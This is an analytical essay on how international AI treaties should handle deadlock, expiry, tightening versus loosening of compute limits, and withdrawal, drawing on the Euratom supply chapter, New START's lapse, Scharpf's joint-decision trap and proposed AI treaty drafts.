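The parties to an AI treaty may fail to agree on a new limit even if the treaty has a competent technical body, an independent reviewer and sensible amendment rules. When that happens, the old terms either continue or lapse, and drafters often settle which in a few words near the end of the text. That choice affects every negotiation under the treaty, because a government judges each proposal against what it would get by refusing.

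### What each side gets by refusing

In a hypothetical treaty, two governments can change a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP only together. One wants 10²³ and the other wants 10²⁶, and each prefers limits closer to its own choice, measured in powers of ten. Without a treaty, companies would train models with 10²⁷ FLOP.

| If the two governments disagree | New limits they could both accept |
|---|---|
| The limit stays at 10²⁴ | None, since any change hurts one of them |
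| The limit lapses and training reaches 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |
| The limit falls to 10²² | 10²³ to 10²⁴ |

Each government's preference stays the same from row to row. In the second row, the result if they cannot agree is only one power of ten from what the permissive government wants, so it can refuse any limit below 10²⁵. That result is four powers of ten from what the cautious government wants, so it will accept almost any limit. In the third row, their positions are reversed.

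In 1988 the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described the danger in the first row, which he called the joint-decision trap. He compared West German federalism, in which the federal and state governments jointly planned and paid for projects such as university buildings, with the European Community's farm policy. In both cases, central decisions required unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement among the member governments. If negotiations fail before governments have a joint policy, each remains free to act alone, but if they already have one, it stays in force. Community ministers kept guaranteeing farm prices that produced huge surpluses because the countries whose farmers gained could block a cut.

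With a compute threshold, deadlock also favours the government that wants a looser limit, because a fixed threshold allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency triples each year, then after five years without agreement, a training run at the threshold could achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much compute at the start. That is a greater loosening than the government had asked for.

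### Euratom's seven-year clause

The Euratom Treaty's rules on nuclear fuel show what can happen when drafters plan a revision but forget to specify what applies if the parties cannot agree on it. The six countries that signed the treaty in 1957 expected uranium to be scarce. The Suez crisis had shown how much they depended on imported oil, and the United States dominated the nuclear industry. Chapter VI therefore created a Supply Agency with a right of option, or first claim, on ores and nuclear fuel produced in the member states. The Agency also had the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, wherever the material came from.

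The drafters knew that their forecast might be wrong. Article 76 let the Council of ministers amend the chapter unanimously at any time. It also provided that seven years after the treaty took effect, the Council "may confirm these provisions in their entirety", and that otherwise it was to adopt new ones. The article set no rule for what would happen if the Council did neither.

The seven years ended on 31 December 1964. At a meeting a month earlier, the Commission had proposed to reserve most of the Agency's powers for shortages, and France's representative had warned that the legal position would become completely uncertain if the Council did not confirm the chapter in time. The Council made no decision.

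France then treated the chapter as no longer in force. Its atomic energy commission bought enriched uranium from West Germany and plutonium from Canada and Italy, and supplied Italy with about two tonnes of enriched uranium, all without going through the Agency. The European Commission discovered these deals mainly in 1968 and took France to the Court of Justice in 1971.

In *Case 7/71* (1971), France pointed out that the drafters had written the rules for a shortage, but there was now a surplus. It said the Agency's role had become a formality and accused some governments of liking the status quo because it spared them from planning their long-term supplies. The Commission relied partly on the voting rules. The Council could confirm the chapter by a simple majority but needed unanimity to replace it, which the Commission said made sense only if confirming the chapter meant keeping rules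 that were still in force.

The Court agreed with the Commission. The members had created a Community of unlimited duration and transferred real powers to it, and they could take those powers back only under an express provision. The Council's failure to act could not end those powers. The old rules stayed in force until the Council replaced them, which it could do at any time.

That temporary basis has lasted more than sixty years. After the judgment, governments that liked the chapter could keep it without a vote, while those that disliked it still needed everyone's agreement to change it. Talks on a second Commission proposal, from 1970, stopped in 1973 when new members joined. In 1979 France asked for a revision. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision adopting new provisions relating to Chapter VI* (1982) would have abolished the Agency's monopoly. The nuclear industry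 had barely existed when the chapter was written, but by 1982 it produced over a fifth of the Community's electricity.

Ippolito (1984) wrote in *Interim Report* that the European Parliament's energy committee found it "politically more advisable" to take no final position yet. The Council never replaced the chapter. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) still contains the seven-year clause.

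Practice diverged from the treaty text almost from the start. From 1960 the Agency let users of natural uranium negotiate directly with suppliers, and if it did not object within eight days, it counted as having concluded the contract. In 1982 the European Commission conceded that the Agency's exclusive right had largely become supervision of contracts made by others, and that some deals bypassed the Agency altogether.

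The Euratom Supply Agency's *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021) keep the Agency's monopoly on concluding contracts but still let users negotiate them freely. A contract is void until the Agency signs it, normally within ten working days. If regular supply is in danger, the Agency can bring back central allocation. The Agency has 17 staff, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency* page.

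Keeping an unused power has some value because governments can use it in a crisis without renegotiating it. *Imported Russian uranium to face trade measures, EU Commission says* (Rinaldi, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the EU planned to restrict new contracts for Russian uranium that the Agency co-signs. But according to *Russia’s nuclear industry remains the EU’s sanctions exception* (de Briant, 2026), those restrictions never materialised because Europe's nuclear industry still depends heavily on Russia.

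The gap between Euratom's text and its practice did little harm because uranium was plentiful. An AI inspectorate that approved every training run within ten days would be a much worse compromise, and outsiders might take years to notice. Euratom's old rules survived because France had already accepted a court that could rule that they were still in force. MIRI's draft treaty has no court, so the United States and China would each decide for themselves whether an expired clause still bound them.

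### New START's expiry

New START had the opposite default. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two governments used in 2021 (Breaking Defense, 2026), so they could not extend it again under its own terms.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the numerical limits, and the United States kept to them too. In 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for another year after the treaty ended. Trump ignored the offer, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. In January 2026 he said, "If it expires, it expires" (DW, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February.

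Nothing binding has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. But Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* describes a situation with no treaty, no tacit understanding and no negotiations. On 20 October Russia was still calling for urgent talks, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Trump had said a day earlier that he was ready to discuss disarmament with Putin and Xi in November.

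The American government had a serious reason to let the treaty expire. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a treaty with one nuclear rival no longer made sense when the United States faced several, as RFE/RL (2026) reported. China was enlarging its arsenal and had refused to join a new pact. But because the treaty's limits ended by default, Washington could shed them without doing anything. If the limits had continued until the parties agreed otherwise, Trump would have had to give three months' notice and claim that extraordinary events had put the country's supreme interests at risk. He might well have done so, but he would have had to defend the decision, and Russia and America's allies would have had three months to bargain over it.

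A continuing treaty would not have brought back the inspections. Like Euratom's Chapter VI, it would have kept in force obligations that one party was already partly ignoring.

### Five years, or no end date

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, is the fullest study of how limits on AI might end. Finke looked at eight agreements: the first START treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the ozone convention and protocol (counted as one). None includes a condition for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

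He then graded seven ways a treaty could loosen or end its limits. The criteria were accuracy (the limits loosen when the danger has really passed), verifiability (the parties can tell whether the condition is met), sovereignty (a state can still change its mind) and precedent (earlier treaties have used the method successfully).

| What loosens or ends the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
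|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

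The grades are one researcher's judgement, and they are not entirely consistent. For example, the paper's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, but its table rates it as medium. Finke ranks accuracy first, which favours waiting for progress in safety, but he doubts anyone can yet define how much progress is enough. In one of his examples, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a safeguard against misuse, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people beat every case within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have loosened its limits too early.

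His proposal therefore postpones the question. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

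If the parties cannot agree on an extension either, the agreement would presumably lapse, since Finke writes that it "should end after 5 years". This is the proposal's weak point, because a government that wanted no limits could reject every set of conditions, decline to extend and wait for the limits to expire, as Washington did with New START. Finke could fix this by keeping the limits in force until the parties agreed on conditions. That would make a hesitant government less willing to sign, but he could still offer it the four-month exit.

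Some of the study's treaty histories also need correcting. It describes Japan as ending the Washington Naval Treaty after a "24-year period", but Japan gave notice in December 1934, less than thirteen years after signing, and the treaty ended two years later. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not six months as the study states. The United States and Russia completed New START's extension two days before the treaty would have expired, not a month before.

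Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI, and he cites the naval treaty's relative success in support. But Article XXIII of that treaty gave each of the five powers a stronger right than withdrawal, because notice from any one of them ended the treaty for all.

MIRI's draft takes nearly the opposite approach. Article XV gives it unlimited duration. Before withdrawing, a party must give twelve months' notice and remove its large chip clusters under supervision.

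The hardware rule addresses a gap in Finke's plan. A state that left with 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours at the chip speeds MIRI assumes. A notice period gives the other parties time to react, but it does little to slow a state that keeps its data centres. If the state had to give up its chips, it would need to replace them before it could train models that quickly.

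However, neither of the two leading powers seems likely to obey, because a government that leaves when it thinks its survival is at stake is unlikely to ship its best computers abroad first. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be able to suppress dangerous AI development elsewhere, which might deter a smaller state from leaving with its chips. But if one of the two leaders left, the coalition would lose most of its strength, and the other leader would face a nuclear power.

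### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

A treaty can also set different rules for tightening and relaxing limits. For instance, it might let a majority of parties lower a compute threshold but require every party's consent to raise it.

The argument for this compares the harm from two kinds of mistake. If a limit is too strict, useful products arrive late, but the parties can raise the limit later. If it is too loose, someone may build a system that nobody can recall. If the second mistake is nine times as harmful as the first, a government should vote for a stricter limit once it sees more than a one-in-ten chance that the current one is too loose.

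Critics can answer that governments would already take the danger into account when they vote, so a rule that favours tightening counts it twice. That would be right if each government cared about everyone's losses. But a government with a leading AI company might bear only a tenth of the harm from a limit that is too loose and all of the harm from one that is too strict. It would then see the loose limit as 0.9 times as bad as the strict one, and would oppose tightening until it thought the chance of danger was above 53%. A lower voting threshold for tightening partly corrects for such governments.

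The strongest objection is that limits could then be tightened but not relaxed. A state with no AI industry loses little by keeping a strict limit, so it could demand something in return for agreeing to relax one, or refuse out of rivalry. This would be Scharpf's trap again, with a deadlock that suits the cautious states. Tying relaxation to a stated condition does not remove the problem. Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause AI incidents on purpose. If the condition were a global project that a certain state had to join, that state could keep the limits in place by staying out. Governments that foresaw these problems would sign only a very loose treaty, or none.

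Tightening the limit should probably be easier than relaxing it, but only temporarily. The thirty states could let a simple majority lower the limit for one year, after which the old limit would return unless two-thirds voted to keep the new one. A two-thirds majority could also raise the limit, so no single state could block a relaxation. An opponent of the lower limit could still wait out the year, but the old limit would then apply, whereas no limit would remain if the whole treaty lapsed.

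The same reasoning could apply to privileges. When Intelsat's old terms continued past their target date, the United States kept its voting majority. An AI treaty could keep its limits in force during a deadlock but reduce a leading state's extra votes each year. The states with the most power to block a new agreement would then have a reason to want one. They would also have a reason to reject the clause at the start, so the other parties may be able to obtain it only while those states still need their chips or factories.

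### Leaving the treaty

All these defaults depend on the dissatisfied party staying in the treaty. Scharpf's governments were trapped because leaving the German federation or the European Community would have harmed them far more than a bad policy did. A leading AI state might lose much less by leaving. If the parties could not agree on a change, that state would either keep the old terms or leave the treaty, whichever it preferred.

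Arms control treaties usually allow a party to withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party normally has to explain those events in its withdrawal notice, but nobody else has to agree with the explanation.

The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice. He argued that the treaty kept the country from building defences against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and that the other signatory, the Soviet Union, no longer existed. Putin called the decision a mistake but did not dispute the American right to make it. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear missiles that had never taken effect. An orderly exit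 from one treaty can therefore damage other agreements that depend on it.

North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was much less orderly. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice in June after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was lifting the suspension and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The United States and many other parties have never accepted the withdrawal as valid, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

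The 1993 notice did some good, because diplomats used the three months to bring North Korea back for nearly a decade. The 2003 episode shows why an AI treaty should state that a suspended notice period restarts from the beginning. Otherwise a government could suspend its notice with one day left and later leave on a day's notice.

If a treaty has no exit clause, a state can leave only if all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. As a last resort, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. It can do so only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot invoke a change that it caused by breaking the treaty.

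Courts have rarely accepted changed circumstances as grounds for leaving a treaty. In 1973 the International Court of Justice rejected Iceland's argument that new fishing methods had released it from an agreement to let the court settle fishing disputes. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary cited the end of communism, the project's poor economics and new environmental knowledge. The judges held that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had clauses for adapting to change.

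The plea has succeeded occasionally. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the war in Yugoslavia justified suspending a trade agreement with that country.

Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That would probably meet the condition about consent, since few governments would agree to restrain themselves if they expected an outsider to overtake them. But negotiators would have discussed this danger from the start, so a court could easily find that they had foreseen it. A party that cited rapid technical progress would face the same problem, and the more thoroughly the treaty provides for change in AI, the harder it would be to call any change unforeseen.

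If drafters want an outsider's progress in AI to release members from their obligations, they should write that into the treaty. Such progress could first trigger an emergency conference, with withdrawal allowed only if the conference failed. A government that feared being overtaken would then have a lawful process to follow before leaving, and the other members would have a chance to change the limits or deal with the outsider first.
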